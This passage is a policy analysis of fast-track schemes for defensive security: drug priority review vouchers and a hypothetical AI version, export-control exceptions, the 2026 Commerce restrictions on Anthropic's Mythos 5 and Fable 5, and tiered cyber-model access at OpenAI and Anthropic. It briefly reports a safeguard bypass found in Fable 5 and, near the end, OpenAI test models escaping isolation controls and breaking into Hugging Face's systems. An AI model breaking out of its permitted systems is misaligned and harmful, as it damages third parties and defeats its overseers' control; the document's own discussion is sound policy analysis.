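The FDA once criticised the scheme. *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers* (Brennan, 2016) reports that in 2016 FDA officials told GAO they had "seen no evidence that the program is effective" and did not support continuing the paediatric programme. They objected that a voucher forces them to prioritise a drug that may not treat a serious condition or improve on existing treatments.

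Vouchers also make staffing harder for the FDA, which cannot predict whether the next one will go to its diabetes reviewers or its cancer reviewers and so cannot hire the right specialists in advance. The fee for using a voucher arrives too late to help much. Vouchers accounted for less than 1 per cent of the agency's reviews in every year from 2011 to 2018, so the total burden was small, but it could fall suddenly on a single team.

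By 2019 the FDA had no position on renewing the paediatric programme, but in its budget request for fiscal year 2027 it asked Congress to make the programme permanent (Snow and Valentine, 2026, *Enough Will They-Won't They! FDA Pushes for Permanent Rare Pediatric Disease PRVs*). The request is better evidence that repeated deadlines do harm than that vouchers work. Snow and Valentine, lawyers who advise drug companies, saw clients struggle to raise money as the programme neared expiry. Some companies rushed to file applications with less FDA advice than usual to get a decision before the cut-off.

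*A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that investment in companies working on rare diseases has increased since the renewal. An effective incentive would have this result, though investors may also have had other reasons. Congress has ordered GAO to study the programme again, including the price of each voucher, how companies used it and the effect on the FDA's workload.

### The Commissioner's voucher

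In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher without waiting for Congress. The agency promised a decision in one or two months for products that served national priorities, such as responding to a health crisis, moving manufacturing to the United States or making drugs affordable. Recipients could not sell the voucher. The FDA could attach it to a particular drug or give a company an "undesignated voucher" to use at its discretion within the programme's aims (Hayes (2025), in *FDA announces new voucher program for drugs tied to national priorities*).

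In practice this was closer to an ordinary fast track than to Ridley's idea, because the FDA usually gave the voucher to the drug whose review it wanted to speed up. The company did not have to produce anything else first.

The FDA chose 22 drugs, and had already picked 18 of them when it published its selection considerations in January 2026. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, could find no stated reason for 13 of the 22 choices, and 10 of the drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House (CSPI's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026)). Without criteria written in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the FDA favoured these companies or chose their drugs because lower prices serve the goal of affordability. Industry groups also asked for more transparency, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press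 FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

The pace caused trouble inside the agency. PBS reported that managers told staff working on an obesity pill that they could skip some regulatory steps to meet the deadline. CSPI cites news reports that one FDA division had to work exclusively on a single voucher drug and still asked for more time. Lumpkin had told Rethink Priorities in 2023 that the FDA could hardly shorten even a six-month review without seriously compromising its quality.

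The programme did save time. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. But the voucher cannot have made much difference in some cases, such as that of a cancer drug approved three days after the FDA announced its voucher.

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner behind the programme, left in May 2026. Fierce Biotech expected the vouchers to survive his departure (*Makary's FDA reforms 'continue to move forward' despite leadership turmoil*), but the FDA has awarded none since. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme, although the health department insists it is still running (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). According to McGovern, companies can still apply, but one of Reuters' sources said their applications do not advance.

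A company deciding whether to spend years on a product cannot rely on a reward that depends on one official. The paediatric law is much more dependable while it is in force. McGuireWoods explains that the law generally requires the FDA to give a voucher to every drug that meets the written criteria, and that a company can appeal a refusal or go to court.

### A voucher for AI

Suppose Congress required a six-month review of powerful AI models and offered a similar reward. A small security company develops a tool that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software, and receives a voucher when the regulator approves the tool. The company sells the voucher to a leading AI company, which uses it to cut the review of its next general-purpose model from six months to two.

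The highest bidder for a voucher would be the company that loses most by waiting. That would often be the company with the most capable model, which may also be the most dangerous. Bids could be high because AI models become outdated quickly. If a model leads the market for only a year, a four-month delay could shorten that lead by a third.

The drug scheme has the same preference for blockbusters, but hurrying a cholesterol drug doesn't bring a disease forward. Hurrying a powerful AI model may bring forward the threat that the hospital tool was meant to address. A rough formula gives the expected effect on the exposure window:

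reduction in window = qd − rm.

Here q is the chance that the voucher caused the defensive tool to arrive early, and d is how many months early it arrived. For the hurried model, r is the chance that it determines when the threat arrives, and m is how many months the voucher saves the model.

Suppose the voucher has a 10 per cent chance of bringing the tool forward by 12 months, or 1.2 months on average. If there is an even chance that the other model sets the date of the threat, releasing that model four months sooner brings the threat forward by two months on average, so the window becomes 0.8 months longer. To break even, the voucher would have to bring forward about one defensive tool in six by 12 months.

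AI vouchers might do better on this measure than drug vouchers have. If a tool has a 50 per cent chance of approval within a year, the prospect of a $150 million voucher is worth about $68 million at the start of the project, nearly ten times as much as in the early-stage drug example. That could persuade a company to begin work it would not otherwise have considered. It could also attract companies that would have built the tool anyway, since most security software already has paying customers.

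Part of the benefit of reviewing a powerful cyber model is the delay itself, if trusted defenders can use the model during that time to repair their software. A voucher that shortened the review by four months would give them four months less to do this, even if the model still had to pass the same safety tests. It would also set a tight deadline for the model that reviewers most need time to understand. Supporters could reasonably defend vouchers by pointing to the unchanged tests when a review involves only paperwork and expert judgement.

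The voucher would be nearly worthless in the United States today, since nobody would pay much to shorten the June order's voluntary 30-day examination. For vouchers to be worth much, Congress would first have to create a long mandatory review, and they would keep their value only while the ordinary review stayed slow. A company that had paid $200 million for one would have a strong reason to oppose any reform that made review faster for everybody.

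### A reward limited to defensive products

The regulator could avoid the worst of these problems by limiting what the voucher can buy.

| Design | What it speeds up | Who would want it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable, usable on any model | The model whose owner will pay most | Nearly every developer | May bring the threat forward |
| Tradable, usable only on defensive products | Another company's defensive product | Developers of defensive products | Fewer buyers, so a lower price |
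| Non-tradable, usable only on defensive products | The same developer's next defensive product | Developers with several such products | Worth nothing to a company with only one |

The last design is the safest. If attackers also gain a quarter of the time saved, speeding up a second defensive product by four months still shortens its exposure window by three months. But this design gives small companies very little. Nearly all the smaller recipients of tropical disease vouchers sold them, while the large drug companies kept or used theirs. A nonprofit with a single drug, like the one behind moxidectin, could not have raised money against a voucher it could not sell.

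A defensive-only voucher also has to offer something that defensive products do not already get. Companies buy drug vouchers for products that would otherwise wait ten months. If every defensive AI product can use a fast track without a voucher, a voucher for that track adds nothing.

The regulator could offer a shorter eligibility test instead. A developer that had already proved it could verify customers and control one tool's output would not have to prove it again for its next tool if it used the same system. Officials would still test the new tool and judge whether it would help attackers more than defenders. The shorter test would save work for both the agency and the applicant without delaying other applications. The reward would be modest and would mainly benefit companies that build a series of defensive tools.

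Small developers need money more than faster review, so the government could pay them instead. A $150 million prize gives a small company as much as a voucher that sells for $150 million, without hurrying a riskier model through review. The obstacle is political. Lumpkin believes vouchers got through Congress partly because they cost the government nothing directly, and Ridley recalls that several senators considered them free. An AI voucher would also look free in the federal budget, even though the hurried review would put people exposed to the model at risk.

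The government could also pay for results, along the lines of Clancy's suggestion. It might release a third of the prize when an independent laboratory confirms that the hospital tool works, and the rest as hospitals install it and repair the flaws it finds. This would give the developer a reason to help with installation, which a voucher cannot speed up.

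## Export licence exemptions for defensive security work

A licence exception is a standing rule that lets defined exports proceed without an individual export licence. An exporter that meets the conditions can ship the same day, while a drug company that uses a priority review voucher still has to wait for a reviewer.

### How a dual-use control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's entry in the list, the destination and sometimes the customer. Exporters apply to BIS, which reviews applications along with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Licence exceptions let some exporters skip the application.

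US export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If a company in Boston gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer in the same office, US law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rules do not cover published software, so anyone can share an open-source security tool.

### The controls that caught defenders

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added entries on "intrusion software" to its control list. This is roughly software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or change how programs run. The entries covered the platforms that command and deliver such software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, according to BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021). BIS saw a risk that buyers would use these items for surveillance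 and espionage.

Defenders need the same items as attackers. A company testing a hospital's network uses a delivery platform to launch a harmless attack on it. A researcher who finds a software flaw explains to the software's maker how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation may count as knowledge for developing intrusion software.

Licence requirements can delay researchers but not attackers, who don't apply for licences. If a foreign software maker needs 10 days to repair a flaw, but the researcher must first wait 30 days for a licence to explain it, hospitals that use the software stay exposed for 40 days instead of 10.

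BIS published a draft of the US version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate and would burden legitimate security work with licences, and that the control on technical knowledge could cripple research. The government abandoned the draft and spent 2016 and 2017 renegotiating the international text.

The new text, published in December 2017, made three changes. It described the controlled tools more precisely, as "command and control" platforms. It excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. Most importantly, it exempted technical knowledge exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. In both cases, the recipient must be responsible for carrying out or coordinating the repair.

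The United States did not adopt the revised controls until October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. Defenders could spend years correcting the wording because the US government had never enforced the original version.

### License Exception ACE, step by step

Even after these changes, the tools themselves remained on the list. The 2021 rule therefore created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The exporter works through the conditions itself, without asking BIS first:

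1. *Is the item on the list?* An exploit by itself generally isn't, and neither is a warning that a flaw exists. A tool specially designed to generate, control or deliver exploits is. The flaw-finding tool from earlier sections would probably be on the list if customers could download it, because it writes exploits.

2. *Where is it going?* ACE never covers embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

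3. *Who will receive it?* Government bodies in a long list of countries of concern generally cannot use ACE, and neither can people acting for them. Private customers in most countries can. In countries such as China, a private customer qualifies if it is a US subsidiary, a bank, an insurer or a medical institution, or if it needs the item for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

4. *Does the exporter know of likely misuse?* If it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission, ACE does not apply.

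In one example from BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), the outcome depends on the third question. A US security professional plans to train the incident-response staff of a corporate partner in a country of national-security concern. The partner then invites a few government officials, who may bring technical consultants.

| Question | Only the company's security staff attend | Officials and their consultants also attend |
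|---|---|---|
| Item | Controlled tools and knowledge | The same |
| Destination | Country of concern, not embargoed | The same |
| Recipient | Private staff who respond to incidents | Includes government recipients |
| Known misuse | None | None |
| Result | No licence needed | Licence needed |

The exporter could presumably solve the problem by holding a separate session for the company's own staff.

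Under ACE, a private hospital in China could receive a penetration-testing tool, which simulates attacks on a network, without a US licence, unless sanctions or another control applied. Sending the tool to a national cyber-response team there would require a licence, but a researcher could, without a licence, explain a particular flaw to the team so that it could coordinate a repair.

BIS expected few exporters to need a licence once ACE was in place. In 2020 it counted 980 shipments, worth about $39 million, in the related categories that already existed. Of these, 120 shipments (12 per cent), worth $1.9 million (5 per cent of the value), went to destinations where it expected to require a licence. BIS had no shipment records for the new categories, which include most of the intrusion tools, so these figures are only a rough guide.

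DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes ACE as highly fact-specific, which limits it to a narrow subset of transactions. A large security company can pay a lawyer to work out whether a customer is acting for a government, but a two-person firm may turn the customer away. Attackers can also obtain a tool through a convincing front company, and the exporter may not have broken the rule if it took reasonable care.

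### Encryption products

Many penetration-testing tools encrypt data, so US rules treat them as encryption products, which use License Exception ENC instead of ACE. ENC relies more on classification and reporting. For many ordinary products, the exporter classifies the product itself and reports the classification to the government once a year. For more sensitive products, including penetration-testing tools, the exporter submits technical details to BIS and can generally start exporting to private customers after 30 days, then reports its sales twice a year.

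Exporters judge each sale under ACE but can rely on a single classification for thousands of sales under ENC. Officials also learn through ENC which products are in circulation. ENC would suit an AI tool that changed little from year to year, but a developer that changed the underlying model every few months would have to keep returning to BIS.

Having two exceptions for similar products created a loophole. ACE excluded exports that the seller knew somebody would misuse, but ENC at first did not, so a seller could avoid the restriction if its attack tool also encrypted data. BIS added the restriction to ENC in May 2022, less than three months after ACE took effect, as Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022) explain in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*. Any fast track with more than one route needs the same misuse restriction in each.

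### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The order of 12 June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came in a letter to Anthropic from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

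The Anthropic order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular transactions. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). That was too little time to start checking users' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Checking passports at login would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, many companies build these models into their own software. A hospital's software supplier, for example, would have had to know which of its engineers were foreign nationals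 and whether any of its products sent requests to the restricted models automatically.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the workaround could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official accused the company of "recklessness".

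Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the problem as narrow and objected that the letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could produce the same results. This finding served Anthropic's interests, but the company also reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

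On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that "a license will no longer be required" for the entities in an annex to the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption included the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change its scope, and Fable 5 remained under the original order.

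Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so the settlement makes the public model less useful to defenders.

### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

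Model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, fit this law best because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the unpublished weights of the most powerful models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so BIS was not enforcing that control when Lutnick wrote his letter.

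A control on weights would also have been ineffective. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of Fable 5 stay on servers while people use the model. The control would therefore have affected few people apart from Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the safeguards.

Restricting access was a much bigger legal step. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In its answers on ACE, it also told security testers they could run their tools for overseas clients from a server in the United States without a licence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

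Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access may eventually give away some of the technology through distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and the regulations don't treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

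This seems like a good answer for foreign nationals inside the country. The comparison doesn't help with users abroad, because sending them the program would be an export. But Anthropic sends them only the model's replies.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of the replies are themselves controlled technology. Detailed instructions for building an attack tool might qualify, and the user does receive them. That would support a control on dangerous outputs, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

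He also restricted the models for everyone abroad, so the order applied to a security engineer at a Canadian hospital just as it did to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded every law the government could rely on, and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of this importance. Anthropic negotiated instead, and got the controls lifted a week after Legion sued. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work faster than litigation. That is plausible for a company that can get daily talks with the government, but a hospital cut off by the same order would not have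 that option.

The legal case for the access controls looks weak, at least until Congress passes the remote-access bill. But Anthropic complied within hours, before any court could consider the question. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement with less consultation than it would need to grant a licence.

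### What defenders lost

More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They warned that taking away strong defensive tools without good reason was dangerous when Chinese models were only months behind. Defense One (2026) cited an official as saying that the National Security Agency's red teams, which simulate attacks to test defences, had lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Project Glasswing.

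Katie Moussouris, a security executive who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar entries, thought the government had repeated the mistake of 2013. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the reported behaviour was ordinary defensive work and that a model that couldn't do it would be worse at repairing software. She was one of the few outsiders who had read the Amazon report, though Anthropic had given it to her.

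The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was especially weak. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. It mattered little for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards anyway and was available only to a small number of trusted partners. If the government was worried about the foreign organisations among those partners, it could have named those organisations.

The critics' arguments partly conflict, however. They also wrote in their letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8 remained available throughout. If other models were nearly as useful, the order did little to stop attackers, but defenders also lost less. The order probably most disrupted teams that had built their work around Mythos and had to rebuild it around something else.

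Some defenders were still waiting for access to Mythos 5 after 30 June. Anthropic had restored the model to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its other domestic and international partners. Commerce had removed the formal licence requirement, but that alone did not give a foreign hospital access.

### A rule or a list of names

ACE and the June exemption both let defenders avoid an individual licence, in very different ways.

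| | License Exception ACE | The 26 June exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone who meets the published conditions | Organisations named in an annex |
| Who decides | The exporter | The Commerce Department |
| Wait for a suitable defender | None | Two weeks for those on the list, longer for others |
| Foreign staff at a US hospital | Mostly allowed | Allowed if the hospital is on the list |
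| How the government changes it | It amends the regulations | The secretary sends another letter |

A list has advantages when the tool is very powerful. Officials can check each name against intelligence that the developer has never seen, and a listed hospital knows it is covered. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the June order for having no published criteria, and the exemption gave unlisted hospitals no published criteria either.

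Lists also work poorly when there are many applicants. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need access and 10 impostors also apply. Under a published rule, the developer admits all the hospitals immediately but catches only half the impostors, so five get in. If officials instead vet 20 applicants a week for a list, they might catch nine of the 10 impostors, but vetting takes about a year and the average hospital waits nearly six months. Five impostors would do little damage with a simple scanner, but even one could cause a disaster with a model like Mythos 5, though a developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least cut the impostor off.

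A list therefore works best as a stopgap. Officials could name a few dozen defenders on the first day, publish a general rule within 60 days and then let the list expire. Mayer Brown notes that BIS has a holding category for items not yet on its main list. Commerce could use that category to publish the technical threshold at which a model becomes a concern, instead of writing to companies one at a time.

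An exception for defenders could reuse ACE's four questions. It would cover access to a hosted model but not a copy of its weights. Embargoed countries would remain excluded. The user would have to be responsible for repairing the systems or software it examined, and its foreign employees would normally qualify too. A developer with reason to suspect misuse would have to cut off the user's access. Commerce could have attached such an exception to the 12 June order, and most of Anthropic's vetted partners would probably have kept access to Mythos 5.

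*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes milder remedies for less serious problems. The remedy for a narrow bypass would be a repair and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. A new agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours and publish its reasons within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

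Like the SAFETY Act's automatic approval of changes, that rule could let a dangerous product through because officials were slow. CAISI, which Rasser wants to be the agency's technical core, has only about 30 staff. A safer version would let the order lapse first for defenders who meet the published conditions, and for everyone else only after the review is complete.

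## Early access to cyber-capable AI for defenders

The companies that make the strongest cyber models already run something close to a fast track. They give selected defenders new models, or less restricted versions of existing ones, that the general public gets later or not at all. Policy researchers call this differential access. OpenAI opened its programme to thousands of users, while Anthropic started with a small group of named partners. Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced who gets the strongest models.

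### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's models refuse many requests that look like hacking, which hinders security teams because they routinely make such requests. In February 2026 the company started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that checks who is asking and then relaxes the refusals. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Individuals prove their identity through an automated check. Anyone who wants the most permissive models must also show that they work in cyber defence.

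OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May:

| Level | Intended users | What the model will do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Ordinary work, with the usual refusals |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Find flaws, analyse malware and test repairs, but not steal passwords or attack other people's systems |
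| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, including defenders of critical infrastructure | Also simulate attacks on live systems that the user has permission to test |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a program that exploits the flaw, the ordinary model refuses and offers a scanner instead. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but will not run it against a live server, while GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it.

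In that example, the user names the server but offers no evidence of controlling it. If this is typical, the main protection at the top level is vetting the user, and anyone who steals an account gets a very dangerous tool. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins. It also warns that customers who do not let it store their sessions may get less access, because it cannot see what they are doing.

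GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer cyber requests than the ordinary model, without being much more capable. That changed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says outperforms its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*). A hospital that fails the access check is now left with a model that is less capable at cyber tasks, as well as one that refuses more often.

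OpenAI now calls its tiers Daybreak Blue, for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for specialised models. By September they had thousands of users in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). A week later the company said it would approve every verified government body in the United States for Daybreak Blue (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). As with the SAFETY Act's block designation, an agency only has to prove that it belongs to the class. This shortcut is reasonable for Blue, which uses OpenAI's mainline models, and governments still have to request Red separately.

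Defenders also have to trust OpenAI with what they find. In late October the company told Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing data. Some feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The company has good reason to keep records of high-risk activity, but a security firm may hesitate to show its best methods to a potential competitor.

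### Anthropic's smaller group

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with a much shorter list. The partners also included Apple, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*. Anthropic's reason for limiting access, as quoted by Security Affairs, was that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models.

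A short list of partners can still protect many people, since every hospital that installs a Windows update benefits from Microsoft's access. A dozen partners are also easier to monitor than 2,000.

Many security weaknesses are not in software vendors' code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had an AI model check the security of a simple personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including a missing setting that would have stopped attackers from forging Brockman's emails, and it fixed them in about an hour (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). A software company could not have made most of these repairs for its customers. This is a good argument for giving AI to many defenders, but it is weaker evidence that they need special access, because Brockman used a publicly available model.

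OpenAI also objects in principle to a short list, saying it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants objective criteria and automated checks to replace manual decisions, though it still decides who gets Daybreak Red. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, added that attackers can do real harm with mid-tier models (Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026)). If so, making defenders wait prevents less harm than it seems to.

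Keeping the access list short does not guarantee secrecy either. Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026) cites reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing and its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). Both companies now grade access by how dangerous the model is, much as IAPS had proposed.

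### The government joins in

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the government a role in this process. A developer can ask officials to test a model against the classified benchmark while still developing it. If officials designate it a covered frontier model, the developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose trusted partners.

Developers and defenders can do little about a decision they dislike. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a developer has little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the White House order does not define the standard. A hospital that officials leave off the list is in a worse position. It could not rely on the order in court, because the order's general provisions specify that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

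President Trump had planned to sign a different version on 21 May, with a window of up to 90 days, but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants the government to adopt AI faster, regretted the cut to 30 days. It described the original window as early access for both federal agencies and defenders of critical infrastructure. But the signed order gives the government access first, so a longer window would have helped a hospital only if the hospital also had access during that window.

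The order also directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. This may be the most useful part of the order for a hospital, because it covers the work that remains after somebody finds a flaw. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the project, did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget.

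### A framework nobody can read

The government began influencing access before the framework existed. On 26 June, after the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic that month, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The 12-day delay was short, but it had no published criteria or deadline. The first users were apparently all US companies, as a post by the Foundation for American Innovation observed, so a Canadian hospital would have had to wait however good its security was.

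On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The text was still unpublished in October, when Conner also asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A month later OpenAI announced that NATO was using its cyber models, processing up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a month (OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*). Allies can evidently get some models, but outsiders cannot tell what part, if any, the framework played in that access.

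Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress warns that, under this system, officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the competitor. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order an imperfect step in the right direction, but thought its vague criteria could let officials use it against companies (The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*).

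The examples about the parties and the president's family are hypothetical, but the FDA Commissioner's voucher attracted similar suspicion. Without criteria written in advance, the voucher's supporters had no good way to disprove that suspicion. Published criteria for trusted partners would therefore protect honest officials too.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. A fast track for defenders would fit well in such a law, because its criteria could also determine who keeps access during a restriction.

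### From early access to federal use

Even with early access to a model, a federal agency can't use it until an agency official authorises the system, which means accepting the security risk of running it. For cloud services, FedRAMP lets agencies reuse one security assessment instead of each starting from scratch.

FedRAMP has already had a fast track for AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that the programme would prioritise conversational AI services for everyday use by federal workers. Eligibility therefore depended on how widely staff would use a product, and a specialised tool for repairing software did not obviously qualify.

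The Foundation for American Innovation wants a standing fast track that selected federal defenders could use whenever a developer releases a new model. It would build on continuous authorisation to operate, which some agencies already use for software that changes often. Officials approve a system once, then monitor it and regularly reassess the risks, so updates do not need separate approval.

Suppose an ordinary authorisation takes six months and a developer releases a new model every four months. By the time officials approve the first model, the second has been out for two months, and they will still be using the first when the third arrives. Under continuous authorisation, they could switch to each new model as soon as it passed a set of standard checks.

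Those checks have to cover the model's behaviour as well as the security of the servers. A new model can behave very differently from the last one, even if the rest of the service is unchanged. During tests at OpenAI this summer, models with reduced safeguards got around their isolation controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident, to teach it to stay within the systems its user had approved. An agency should run a similar test before each switch, and keep the old model if the new one fails.

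The Foundation would start with small, vetted teams at agencies such as CISA, the NSA and the FBI. Giving unreleased models to the whole government would slow purchasing and create more opportunities for theft. The teams' findings would need protection too, since a list of unpatched flaws in federal networks could help an attacker.

Price is becoming less of an obstacle. OpenAI's agreement with the General Services Administration halves usage charges for federal, state, local and tribal governments until the end of 2028. This discount should help counties with small security budgets, though they still need someone who knows how to use the model.

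### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. Brockman wrote in August that companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber abilities "only a few months behind the frontier". Neither OpenAI's identity checks nor the government's framework can stop attackers from using a model already on their own computers.

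Suppose that "a few months" means between four and seven, counting from the day the leading model is ready. Suppose also that the developer takes a month to vet its partners once the government has finished with the model. The partners would have this much time before attackers caught up:

| Government access before partners | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months |
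| 30 days | 2 months | 5 months |
| 90 days | None | 3 months |

The 30-day period uses up a third of the partners' head start if the lag is four months, and a sixth if it is seven. Federal agencies may use the time to repair their own networks, but most hospitals do not run on those networks and would not benefit directly from the repairs.

Developers could avoid this loss by vetting partners while the government examines the model. The partners would then have the full three or six months. The order doesn't seem to forbid this, but officials and developers would have to choose partners before they knew all the results of the examination. If it found a serious problem, they could still remove a partner, or the developer could delay the release.

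OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before strong offensive abilities become widely available. That seems right, although OpenAI sells the products it wants defenders to use. The number of flaws defenders repair during the window matters more than the number they find.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

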